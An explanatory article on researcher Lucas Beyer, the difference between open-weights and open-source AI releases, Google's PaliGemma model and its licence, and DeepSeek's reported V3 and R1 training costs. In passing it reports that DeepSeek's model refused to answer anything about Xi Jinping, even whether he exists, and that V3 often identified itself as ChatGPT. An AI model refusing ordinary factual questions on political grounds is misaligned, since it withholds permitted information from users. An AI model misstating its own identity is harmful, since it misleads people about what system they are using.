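# Lucas Beyer on open-weights models, DeepSeek and Chinese AI labs

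## Who Lucas Beyer is and what open weights are

Lucas Beyer is a computer-vision researcher who has worked in Zurich since 2018, first for Google, then for OpenAI and then for Meta. He is a lead author of the Vision Transformer, which brought the architecture behind today's language models to images, and he posts on X as @giffmana. At Google he helped release several models that anyone can download, including PaliGemma (2024), which takes images and text and produces text. He also comments publicly on other people's models, including those of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose downloadable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

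The usual term for such models is "open weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run it. Many people say "open source" instead, as Beyer has, although an open-source release has to contain much more than the weights.

### From Aachen to Meta

Beyer was born in 1988, holds French and German citizenship and grew up in Belgium. He studied at RWTH Aachen University in Germany from 2006 to 2018, according to his July 2024 CV. He earned a diploma in computational engineering, started a doctorate in physics simulation but dropped it after a few months, and then completed one on computer vision for robots. After two summer internships at Google in Los Angeles, he joined the company's Zurich research group in July 2018. By 2024 he was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he co-led research on multimodal models, which handle more than one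 kind of data.

OpenAI hired Beyer in December 2024, together with Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, two of his regular co-authors. The Decoder reported the hires on 4 December in *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*, and heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* quotes OpenAI's press release about them. On his homepage from this period, Beyer describes himself as a co-founder of OpenAI's Zurich office.

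Beyer stayed at OpenAI less than seven months. In late June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired all three men, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed their departure, according to Reuters. Beyer announced the move on X on 26 June (Gerut, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*, Fortune, 2025). He planned to remain in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025).

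Google employed Beyer when he worked on PaliGemma. He had just started at OpenAI when DeepSeek's models made headlines between December 2024 and February 2025, and he was still there through the spring. He joined Meta in the summer of 2025. All three companies had a commercial stake in the subject. OpenAI sold access to models without releasing their weights, and DeepSeek advertised its own models as better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost. Meta had built its reputation in AI partly on downloadable models. No source shows that any of the three told Beyer what to post, but an employee may know things he cannot publish, and he has reasons to hold back or to show enthusiasm that an outsider lacks.

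### Weights, training and GPU-hours

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Anyone with the finished weights, the network's design and enough hardware can run the model themselves instead of depending on a company that holds the weights.

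In *Transformers in Vision*, an October 2021 guest lecture for Stanford's CS25, Beyer explained that researchers divide this work into two stages. The first is pre-training, a long run on a large, general dataset. It produces a base model, which has broad abilities but is not specialized for any task. The second is transfer, in which someone adapts the base model to a specific task. Beyer's group almost always did this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a much smaller dataset for that task.

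He and his colleagues had built a benchmark of 19 visual tasks to measure how well a base model transfers. Some tasks use ordinary photographs, some use satellite images, and some require counting the objects in a scene. The model sees only a few examples of each class before the test. Beyer had his audience try the same kind of task by showing them five satellite pictures from each of three classes and asking them to classify a new one. People can do this because they have already seen a lot of the world, and pre-training is meant to give a model similar experience.

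Language models go through the same two stages. The base model learns to continue text. Its developers then fine-tune it on instructions and good answers ("instruction tuning"), which produces the chat assistant that most people know.

Pre-training is the expensive part, and its size is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Beyer counted in GPU-weeks. He showed his students a training curve that looked completely flat after eight GPU-weeks, which is 1,344 GPU-hours, whether one processor runs for eight weeks or eight run for one week. He said a reasonable person would have stopped there. His group kept going, and after eight GPU-months (roughly 5,800 GPU-hours) the improvement was plain. Multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost of a run, but that figure leaves out every other run the group tried, including the ones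 it abandoned.

The lecture also shows why outsiders want a model's weights and not just the paper. The standard public dataset, ImageNet, had 1.3 million images, and another public set had about ten times as many. Google had an internal collection of 300 million labelled images. Larger models gained little from the smallest set but kept improving on the largest. A university group could not have rebuilt the best of these models because it did not have Google's images. With the weights, it could fine-tune the model on a few dozen images of its own.

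Distillation is another way to use a finished model. A developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. Beyer is first author of a 2022 paper on the method, *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*. On his homepage, he sums up the recipe as distilling for a very long time and giving teacher and student consistent inputs. It took ResNet-50, a widely used older network, to 83% accuracy on ImageNet, which he called the best result ever for that network. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, a developer can attempt it on a closed model by sending it questions and collecting the answers. Keeping weights secret therefore does not fully protect what a company has trained.

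### What a release has to contain

An open-weights release can consist of a file of numbers, called weights, and enough code to run the model. People can then use the model, fine-tune it and probe its behaviour, but they cannot find out what it was trained on or rebuild it. An open-source release adds the training code and enough information about the data to do both.

The European Open Source AI Index is a public database that grades models by what their makers disclose. It has separate entries for the weights of the base model and the end-user model, and for the data behind each. It also covers training code, several kinds of documentation and the licence.

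DeepSeek advertised its models as open source, but in January 2025 Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) reviewed the model family for the Index and concluded that it was "at best 'open weights'". DeepSeek had withheld crucial parts of the training process, the pre-training data and the instruction-tuning data. In a summary that a participant copied into *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they described the models as more open than some famous rivals but too closed for serious auditing or scientific scrutiny.

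| Part of the release | Open weights | Open source | DeepSeek's models, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Not required | Yes | Crucial parts missing |
| Pre-training data, or enough detail to rebuild the model | Not required | Yes | No |
| Instruction-tuning data, or equivalent detail | Not required | Yes | No |

DeepSeek later published more software. According to the forum thread, this included a faster routine for one step of running a model on Nvidia chips, a library for communication between processors and a file system for heavy data traffic. These tools are useful to engineers at other labs, and one participant called the release an infrastructure success story but repeated that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was not open-source AI. The company considered publishing the complete system it uses to run its models but decided against it for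 the time being. None of this software fills the gap in the data, a gap other providers share. When the Open Data Institute (ODI) assessed 22 models for data transparency, including others labelled open source, only five providers reached the level it calls high maturity.

### What a licence can take back

The owner of a model's weights attaches a licence that sets what people may do with them after downloading. It may rule out commercial use, require a credit or exclude certain users. *Openness Index V1.0*, a scheme for scoring models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores licence terms from 0 to 3. A model gets a 3 only if businesses can use it without attribution or meaningful limits. Weights that anyone can download but nobody may use commercially score 0, the same as weights the company never released. A start-up would agree with that score, but it undervalues these weights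 for academics, who can do plenty under a non-commercial licence.

Meta's Llama models are the best-known case of restricted open weights. Their licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for permission. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes both Llama and the models of the French company Mistral as "open" in name but with restrictive licences. This is only partly right for Mistral, which has released several models under the permissive Apache licence.

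DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1, and later a version of its V3 model, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. That licence is more permissive than Meta's, but it does not cover material that DeepSeek never released. Under the European Open Source AI Index's criteria, the entire project should have recognised open-source licences, including data sources and training code.

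### Beyer's own releases before PaliGemma

Beyer's earlier work at Google includes the Vision Transformer paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. The method cuts a picture into small squares, which a transformer processes the way a language model processes words. Google published fine-tuning code and weights for versions trained on public ImageNet data. It did not publish the 300-million-image collection used for the paper's strongest results, or the weights trained on it.

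In 2022 Google made public big_vision, the codebase Beyer's group used to train its models. It contains training and evaluation code and links to the weights from a number of papers. An outsider with enough computing power can use it with the public ImageNet data to train a Vision Transformer from scratch, so this part of the work is close to fully open source.

SigLIP followed in 2023. It is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and its caption. Earlier models of this type learned by picking the right caption out of a batch. SigLIP learns to judge separately whether each picture and caption match, which makes it easier to scale up. Google released the weights and the code to run them, but not the training data, a huge in-house collection of images and text from the web.

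| Release | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Yes, for versions trained on ImageNet data | Yes, for fine-tuning | ImageNet was already public; Google's internal images stayed private |
| big_vision | Links to weights from several papers | Yes, including training | None of its own |
| SigLIP | Yes | Yes, to run the model | No |

On his homepage, Beyer describes the SigLIP work as "open-sourcing best vision encoder and image-text model", though by the definitions above it was an open-weights release. Many people in the field use "open source" this way. Reuters, in its story about his move, wrote that Meta had once had a reputation as a leader in "open-source AI models". So when Beyer praises or criticises "open source" in a post, he may well mean only downloadable weights.

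### Reading a researcher's posts

Beyer makes most of his comments about other labs on social media. He had about 70,000 followers on X when OpenAI hired him, according to *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*, a notice from the regional business-promotion agency Greater Zurich Area. While still at Google, he often posted about OpenAI's research and commented on the controversies around the company.

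Posts like these are good evidence for some things, such as Beyer's own contract. He wrote under his own name, on a known date, that he was joining Meta and that talk of a $100 million signing bonus for him was "fake news". The exchange that followed is harder to use as evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spread the $100 million figure, and a commenter suggested he had done so to make anyone with an offer from Meta feel underpaid. Beyer replied, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that". In Gerut's account, which includes the comment, the reply is a dry joke that may or may not contain a real belief about Altman's motives. Quoted without the comment, it looks like admiration for Altman.

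Reposts are even weaker evidence. In late 2024, Beyer reposted an enthusiastic message on the social network Bluesky about the test scores of o3, then OpenAI's newest model. Someone else had written the message, and Beyer worked for OpenAI at the time.

In early 2025, Beyer wrote on Bluesky that someone had noticed DeepSeek refusing to answer anything about Xi Jinping, even whether he exists. He said this had led him to write a short piece on safety fine-tuning, the training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. He did not say that he had tried it himself, and he gave no opinion in the post on whether DeepSeek was right to release its weights or on Chinese labs in general.

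In lectures, he has room to say how sure he is. At Stanford, a student asked whether a smarter choice of starting weights could replace much of pre-training. Beyer thought not. He suspected that large models work partly by remembering similar things from their training, but added that he knew of no evidence for this. In a short post, he would probably have kept the suspicion but might have left out the caveat. Papers are worded more carefully still, but they express the views of a group. The PaliGemma report has 35 authors, so a sentence in it about the value of open models is not necessarily one Beyer would have written.

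Evidence of a considered position would be the same view repeated on several dates, preferably under more than one employer, or a longer text in which Beyer gives his reasons. A single joke is not enough, and his silence about a model is even weaker evidence, because he may have had no opinion, no time, or an employer whose plans he could not discuss.

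## PaliGemma, the open model Beyer co-led in 2024

PaliGemma is a vision-language model that Google released on 14 May 2024. Beyer and Xiaohua Zhai led its development. It has just under 3 billion parameters, or weights, which was small even then. It is not an assistant, and its developers expected people to download it and fine-tune it for their own tasks.

### One picture and one question

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of every task tested. One is a photo of a watch with the question "what brand of watch is this?" and the correct answer, "breitling".

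The software first resizes the photo to a square, 224 pixels on each side in the smallest version. The image encoder, a 400-million-parameter model called SigLIP-So400m, divides the square into a 16-by-16 grid and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 256 patches. A language model can't use these vectors directly, so a single layer of weights, the linear projection, converts each one to the format that Gemma-2B uses for words. Gemma-2B is a small language model whose weights Google had released a few months earlier. It then processes the patches and pieces of text in the same way, and both are called "tokens".

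The image tokens go first. The prompt follows, starting with a short task label, here "answer en" for an answer in English. Gemma-2B then produces the answer one token at a time.

In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens, and a mask sets which ones. Language models normally use a mask that limits each token to those before it. PaliGemma places the image before the question, so with that mask the question could not influence how the model processes the image. Beyer's team removed the restriction for the input, so image and question tokens can all draw on each other. Only the answer keeps the normal mask, because the model has not yet generated its later tokens. The team also tried the normal mask on the question alone, and then on both the question and the image. Both versions worked, but clearly less well.

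PaliGemma can also handle tasks whose answers are not words. The team added 1,024 tokens for positions in the image and 128 for the shapes of objects, so when asked to "detect" a cat, the model can output the corners of a box around it.

### Training

Training started from SigLIP and Gemma-2B weights that anyone could already download. The SigLIP encoder had already processed 40 billion image-text pairs.

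| Stage | Image size in pixels | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: encoder and language model, separately | – | Published weights reused | – |
| 1: both parts together | 224 × 224 | 1 billion | Just under 3 days on 256 chips |
| 2: higher resolution | 448 × 448 | 50 million more | 15 hours on 256 chips |
| 2, continued | 896 × 896 | 10 million more | 15 hours on 256 chips |
| 3: fine-tuning for one task | Any of the three | Depends on the task | 20 minutes to 10 hours on older chips |

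Stages 1 and 2 trained the model to caption images in over 100 languages, transcribe text in images, answer questions and locate objects. Other software generated many of the labels, but none came from a larger commercial vision-language model. LLaVA, a popular open model at the time, was trained on instruction data generated by GPT-4, which is a form of distillation.

Stages 1 and 2 of PaliGemma's final training run took roughly 26,000 chip-hours in total on TPUs, Google's AI processors. This excludes the compute used to train SigLIP and Gemma-2B and to run the paper's experiments.

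### Why the team stopped at a base model

Beyer and his colleagues released PaliGemma without instruction tuning, which most vision-language models of the time had. They chose training tasks to force the model to learn many skills, whether or not the result was pleasant to use, and they admit that the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) are not "user (or benchmark) friendly". During fine-tuning, the model mostly has to learn which of its skills a task needs and what an answer should look like.

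The PaliGemma paper concludes with the hope that the base model will be a useful starting point for research on instruction tuning and for specific applications, and that it "encourages clearer separation of base models and fine-tunes in VLM research". That separation matters because if two labs publish only finished assistants and one scores higher, outsiders cannot tell whether better pre-training or better tuning data made the difference. With a base model, a researcher can hold the pre-training fixed and vary the rest.

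But PaliGemma is a poor model to try casually. On the download page for the smallest pretrained checkpoint, Google warns that it is not meant for conversation. The team also made "mix" checkpoints, fine-tuned on many tasks at once, for people who want to try the model quickly.

PaliGemma was fairly easy to fine-tune. With one standard group of settings, it scored within 2.5% of its carefully tuned result on 37 of 43 measures, although it scored 60% lower on captions for scientific figures. On most tasks, 256 training examples were enough to get within 20% of the score with the full dataset, and about 4,000 were enough to get within 10%. Those figures come from the best of several runs, so someone who tries once should expect a lower score.

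### Results on almost 40 tasks

The team fine-tuned PaliGemma separately for each of more than 30 benchmarks and tested some of the resulting models on other tasks without further training. They had removed near-copies of the test images from the pre-training data. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about photos (VQAv2) | 83.2 | 85.6 | – |
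| Questions about satellite images (RSVQA-lr) | 92.6 | 93.1 | – |
| Questions about text in photos (TextVQA) | 55.5 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) | 43.7 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Questions about infographics (InfoVQA) | 28.5 | 40.5 | 47.8 |

The watch comes from TextVQA, where the smallest version often cannot make out the writing. Infographics stayed hard at every size.

Beyer and colleagues describe PaliGemma as comparable to Google's earlier 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X. On MMVP, a set of image pairs chosen to confuse common image encoders, PaliGemma scored 47.3%, against 38.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 40.7% for Google's Gemini. The comparison favored PaliGemma, because the team had first fine-tuned it on a large set of short questions about photos, while GPT-4V and Gemini were general assistants.

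The paper also corrects an error in two of the team's earlier PaLI papers, both co-authored by Beyer. Those papers had reported validation scores as test scores on a benchmark for describing buttons in phone apps.

### Three experiments for other labs

Much of the paper consists of ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see how much it mattered. The team ran most of them with a stage 1 of 100 million examples, a tenth of the full length. The shorter stage 1 did not hurt any task significantly, but skipping it altogether gave the worst results. A lab with a modest budget and suitable data can therefore get much of the benefit with a tenth of the stage 1 training.

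Another experiment tested whether to connect the encoder and language model with a single layer or with a small neural network, as many groups did. When all weights could change, the single layer averaged 77.2 points after fine-tuning and the small network 77.1. When everything except the connection was frozen, they scored 70.7 and 69.7. The choice of connector hardly mattered, but training the rest of the model, which requires having its weights, added about seven points.

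The third result is that higher resolution helps partly by giving the model more computation. Larger images contain more detail, but they also produce more tokens, which means more computation per picture. To separate the two effects, the team shrank images to 224 pixels, enlarged them again and gave them to the 448-pixel model. On the tasks where resolution helped, about half of the gain remained without the added detail, so a researcher comparing models at different resolutions may overestimate how much the sharper images helped.

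### What Google released, and on what terms

*Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (Warkentin, Zhai and Peran, 2024) announced pretrained, fine-tuned and mix checkpoints. People could download them from several sites, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Academics could also apply for Google Cloud credits. The team trained the model with big_vision, a public codebase that also contains the code for fine-tuning and running it and the settings for every fine-tuned version.

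The release did not include the training data. Google names the pre-training datasets in its model card and describes how it filtered out pornography, toxic text and personal information, but Beyer and colleagues state that some datasets remain private. They do not say which, though WebLI, Google's in-house collection from the public web, is the obvious candidate. An outsider can repeat stage 3 but not stage 1, so PaliGemma was an open-weights release.

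The licence is Google's own, and users must accept it on Hugging Face before downloading the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024) do not ban commercial use. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must also pass on Google's restrictions in enforceable form. Those restrictions are in Google's separate *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google may change, and include bans on copyright infringement and illegal activities. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", even though the downloaded files are on users' own disks.

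The terms also cover models distilled from Gemma. A new model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly counts as a derivative, even if it contains none of Google's weights. The MIT licence that DeepSeek later used for R1 has no such conditions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) keep these clauses for the models they cover, but Gemma 4 has a separate licence.

Google offers PaliGemma's pretrained weights "for fine-tuning", but labels some checkpoints, including one fine-tuned on photo captions, as available "for research purposes only". The download pages for the pretrained and captioning checkpoints both link to the Gemma terms, which contain no research-only clause, so it is unclear whether the label binds anyone. Restrictions on the captioning data might explain the label, but Google gives no reason. The label has not stopped people from downloading the captioning checkpoint,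 whose page shows 234,370 downloads in a month, compared with 176,429 for the smallest pretrained one.

### PaliGemma 2

Keysers and Steiner (2024) announced PaliGemma's successor in *Introducing PaliGemma 2* on 5 December 2024, when Beyer was already moving to OpenAI. Andreas Steiner led the project. Beyer is one of its 18 authors but was not in the core team of three.

*PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) kept the image encoder and training recipe but replaced the language model with three sizes of Gemma 2, giving models of 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters. At the original size, the average score rose by less than a point. Moving up to 10 billion parameters helped more, but going on to 28 billion often added little. Fine-tuned versions beat the best earlier systems at some specialised tasks, such as reading sheet music, where the share of wrong symbols fell from 5.1% to 2.3%.

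The labels were no clearer for PaliGemma 2. Google's *PaliGemma 2 model card* for a 10-billion-parameter mix checkpoint limits it to research purposes, while Google DeepMind's *PaliGemma 2* page presents the mix models as ready for common uses.

### Searching documents by their appearance

Software for searching PDFs usually extracts the text first, which can lose charts, tables and layout. *ColPali* (2024) presents a system that searches images of the pages instead. Its developers chose PaliGemma because it was small, did well on documents and came in many checkpoints.

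They discarded the text that PaliGemma would normally write and kept the vectors its language model computes for every token, including every patch of the page. A new layer shortens each vector to 128 numbers. The user's query goes through the same process. To score a page, the program takes each query vector, finds the page vector that matches it best and adds up the results:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩

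Here qᵢ is a vector from the query, dⱼ is a vector from the page, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The developers trained the system on 118,695 pairs of queries and pages, using eight GPUs. Each step raised the score of the right page relative to the best-scoring wrong one. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

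A paid interface to a chat model returns text. It does not normally return a vector for each patch of an image, and customers cannot attach a new output layer and train through the model with their own objective. ColPali therefore could not have been built in this form without access to model weights. Its developers did use a closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to write the questions for 37% of the training pairs, since that job required only text.

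*Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) raises doubts about how large ColPali's advantage is. The test pages were clean and sharp, and the rival systems read them with Tesseract, a text-recognition program that was no longer state of the art. That weakens the case for ColPali as a product, but not the point about access.

### Controlling robots

The company Physical Intelligence used PaliGemma to control robots. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) started from PaliGemma's weights because it could already recognize and name many objects. They added 300 million weights, called the "action expert", and trained the whole model on over 10,000 hours of robot data. The model takes camera images, a command such as to fold laundry, and the angles of the robot's joints. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into the next 50 movements. The robot can carry out up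 to 50 movements a second.

At each step, the action expert uses PaliGemma's internal attention values, which the program stores to avoid processing the images again. A text interface does not expose these values. The delay from sending images to a distant server would also have been a problem.

But PaliGemma was replaceable. Black and colleagues write that they chose it because it was convenient and small, and that their method works with any pretrained vision-language model. They needed pretrained weights, but might have got them through a private agreement with another lab. It is also hard to say how much PaliGemma's knowledge contributed. The comparison model they trained without it had 470 million parameters, a seventh of π0's 3.3 billion, so any difference in performance could come partly from size.

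Other researchers have since built on π0. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) applies it to soft robots, and *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (November 2026) cites both π0 and PaliGemma. The private data evidently did not hinder Black and colleagues, who call PaliGemma "open-source", using the term as loosely as Beyer does.

### Beyer on open releases before DeepSeek-V3

Beyer put his name to at least one statement about open releases before DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The PaliGemma paper ends with the hope that an untuned base model would help other researchers. The whole group signed the paper, but Beyer has a stronger connection to that statement than most of them because he was first author and co-lead. The paper makes a practical argument about research. It does not claim that companies ought to release their weights, and it does not weigh the risks of doing so.

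Google's launch post goes further and praises "the power of collaboration and open research", but Warkentin, Zhai and Peran signed it, not Beyer. The PaliGemma paper mentions Chinese models only as technical peers. It lists Alibaba's Qwen-VL and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL beside Western models in a comparison of training lengths, without commenting on their origin.

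## DeepSeek's reported training costs and Beyer's reaction, December 2024 to February 2025

DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024. Beyer tried it the next day and shared the result in an X post about the model's training data. The wider argument over DeepSeek peaked a month later and was mostly about money, because the company had put the cost of training V3 at just $5.576 million. No X posts by Beyer about that figure, R1 or the market panic of late January have been found.

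### Two models in four weeks

V3 is a general-purpose language model. DeepSeek published the weights with a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In the company's own tests, V3 scored 90.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, against 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was better at fixing real software bugs, scoring 50.8% to V3's 42.0%.

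V3 did less well on some outside tests, coming 22nd on AidanBench, which rewards varied but coherent answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that result in *DeekSeek v3 The Six Million Dollar Model* but still thought V3 was plausibly as good as GPT-4o. Few people would have cared how little V3 cost if it had been a weak model.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It reasons at length before answering, and it matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. R1 has the same architecture as V3, and DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores correct answers higher than wrong ones, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. R1 therefore reused V3's expensive pre-training and needed only this extra stage.

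DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence from the start. It initially released V3 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited certain uses.

### Why V3 needed less computing

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of weights in each layer. In most layers, DeepSeek replaced that block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, counting higher-scoring experts more. A shared expert also processes every token.

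The amount of computation depends mainly on the 37 billion active weights, so V3 was cheap to train for its size. But memory use depends on all 671 billion, which made the model too big for a normal computer.

The experts sit on different chips. If the router favoured a few of them, the other chips would sit idle while still using up GPU-hours. DeepSeek dealt with this by adjusting the router after every training step, making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

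### From GPU-hours to dollars

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The GPU was Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market because of US export rules. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate of what renting the same computing time would have cost, not what DeepSeek spent.

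The reported GPU-hours are consistent with the other numbers in the paper. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of text, and V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2.664 million GPU-hours. With 2,048 chips running at once, that is about 54 days.

Mowshowitz considered $2 an hour fair or even a little high. At $3 an hour, the total would be $8.4 million, still far below the sums people were comparing it with.

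### Could the chips have done it?

The number of operations in a training run can be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of text. Each active weight needs about six operations per token: two to produce the model's prediction, and four to work out how the weights should change. For V3's pre-training this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The reported 2.664 million GPU-hours are about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip would have needed to perform about 340 trillion useful operations a second.

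That is a modest speed for an H800. A calculation in *Artemium's Shortform*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, puts the chip's maximum at 1,400 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for much of the training. Training V3 in the reported hours required about a quarter of that speed. The LessWrong calculation assumes that a training run can reach 40% of the maximum, which would make the reported hours enough for about 1.7 times as much work. The six-operations rule leaves out some computation, especially on long texts, but that margin leaves room for it.

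The mixture-of-experts design makes the figure possible. If all 671 billion weights had processed every token, each chip would have had to run at more than four times its maximum speed. The design also explains most of the gap with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as many GPU-hours, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3.

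The calculation shows that DeepSeek could have trained the model it described in the hours it reported, and Epoch AI also found it implausible that the company had misreported the cost. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported its hours honestly. Anyone can download V3 and count its weights, but outsiders can't verify how many tokens it was trained on.

Some people on X claimed that DeepSeek secretly owned 50,000 H100s. Even if it did, that would not contradict the figure. AI labs own many more GPUs than they use in any single run, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out.

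### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek warned that the $5.576 million covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on the design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data. It counts the chips at their rental price during the run, but a company that builds its own cluster has to pay for all of it up front. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on reasoning produced by a model from the R1 series, and the $10,000 for the last stage can hardly include the cost of developing that model.

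Reporting only the final training run is normal, and Beyer's team gave PaliGemma's training time on the same basis. But the excluded costs can be much larger than the cost of the final run. Most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The investor Gavin Baker argued on X on 27 January that a lab could produce a model as good as R1 with a $6 million run only if it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

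Several people tried to estimate DeepSeek's total spending. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects put computing alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper, whose combined pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. Mowshowitz quotes Lambert's overall estimate in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. SemiAnalysis based its estimate on the chips it believed DeepSeek could use, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.

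| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | $5.576 million | Computing for V3's final run, at rental prices |
| Lambert, in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* | $500 million to over $1 billion a year | Running the whole company |
| SemiAnalysis | About $1.6 billion | Buying the servers |
| SemiAnalysis | $944 million | Operating them |

The larger amounts are outsiders' estimates for a private company. They are not the price of V3, because servers last for years and DeepSeek used its own to develop and run several models. But they rule out the popular story of a tiny team with a few million dollars. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2020, according to *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a paper from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute.

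Mowshowitz seems to have been right in late January that DeepSeek probably carried out the final run for about $5.5 million and that its full costs were orders of magnitude higher. Demis Hassabis, who heads Beyer's former employer Google DeepMind, was more dismissive, calling DeepSeek "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", as Fortune (2025) reported on 10 February. He had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor, but his remark is compatible with the $5.576 million figure, since a model can be cheap because the whole field is becoming more efficient.

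### The January panic and the $294,000

DeepSeek's app reached the top of the US iPhone chart in late January. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by more than $500 billion. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier.

By then many people were treating the $5.576 million as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1. Even *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, introduces R1 as a model "developed at a fraction of the cost".

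DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed Nature article. The cost was $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to a Reuters report excerpted on Slashdot. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would be 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on all 512 chips. It covers turning V3's base model into R1, but not training V3 itself. Adding DeepSeek's figure for V3 gives about $5.87 million for both models, again excluding the research behind them.

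ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* concludes that DeepSeek "appears vindicated" and recalls Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training OpenAI's foundation model had cost more than $100 million. That conclusion goes too far, because the $294,000 covers only the last stage of R1's training. Altman was talking about a foundation model, so V3 is the fairer comparison, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which costs he was counting. Peer reviewers' checks on whether a method makes sense also don't include an audit of the company's accounts.

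In testimony to the US Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen addressed the wider conclusions people drew from V3's cost. He saw some merit in the argument that US export controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies, but he rejected the claim that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary.

### Beyer asks V3 what it is

Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* preserves the full text of Beyer's post of 27 December 2024. Users had noticed that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Beyer confirmed that this "actually reproduces as of today". In eight attempts, V3 identified itself as ChatGPT five times and as DeepSeek-V3 three times. He added: "Gives you a rough idea of some of their training data distribution."

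OpenAI had announced about three weeks earlier that it was hiring him. He was commenting on a competitor of his new employer, and on signs that the competitor's model had learned from his employer's product. He did not mention either fact in the post.

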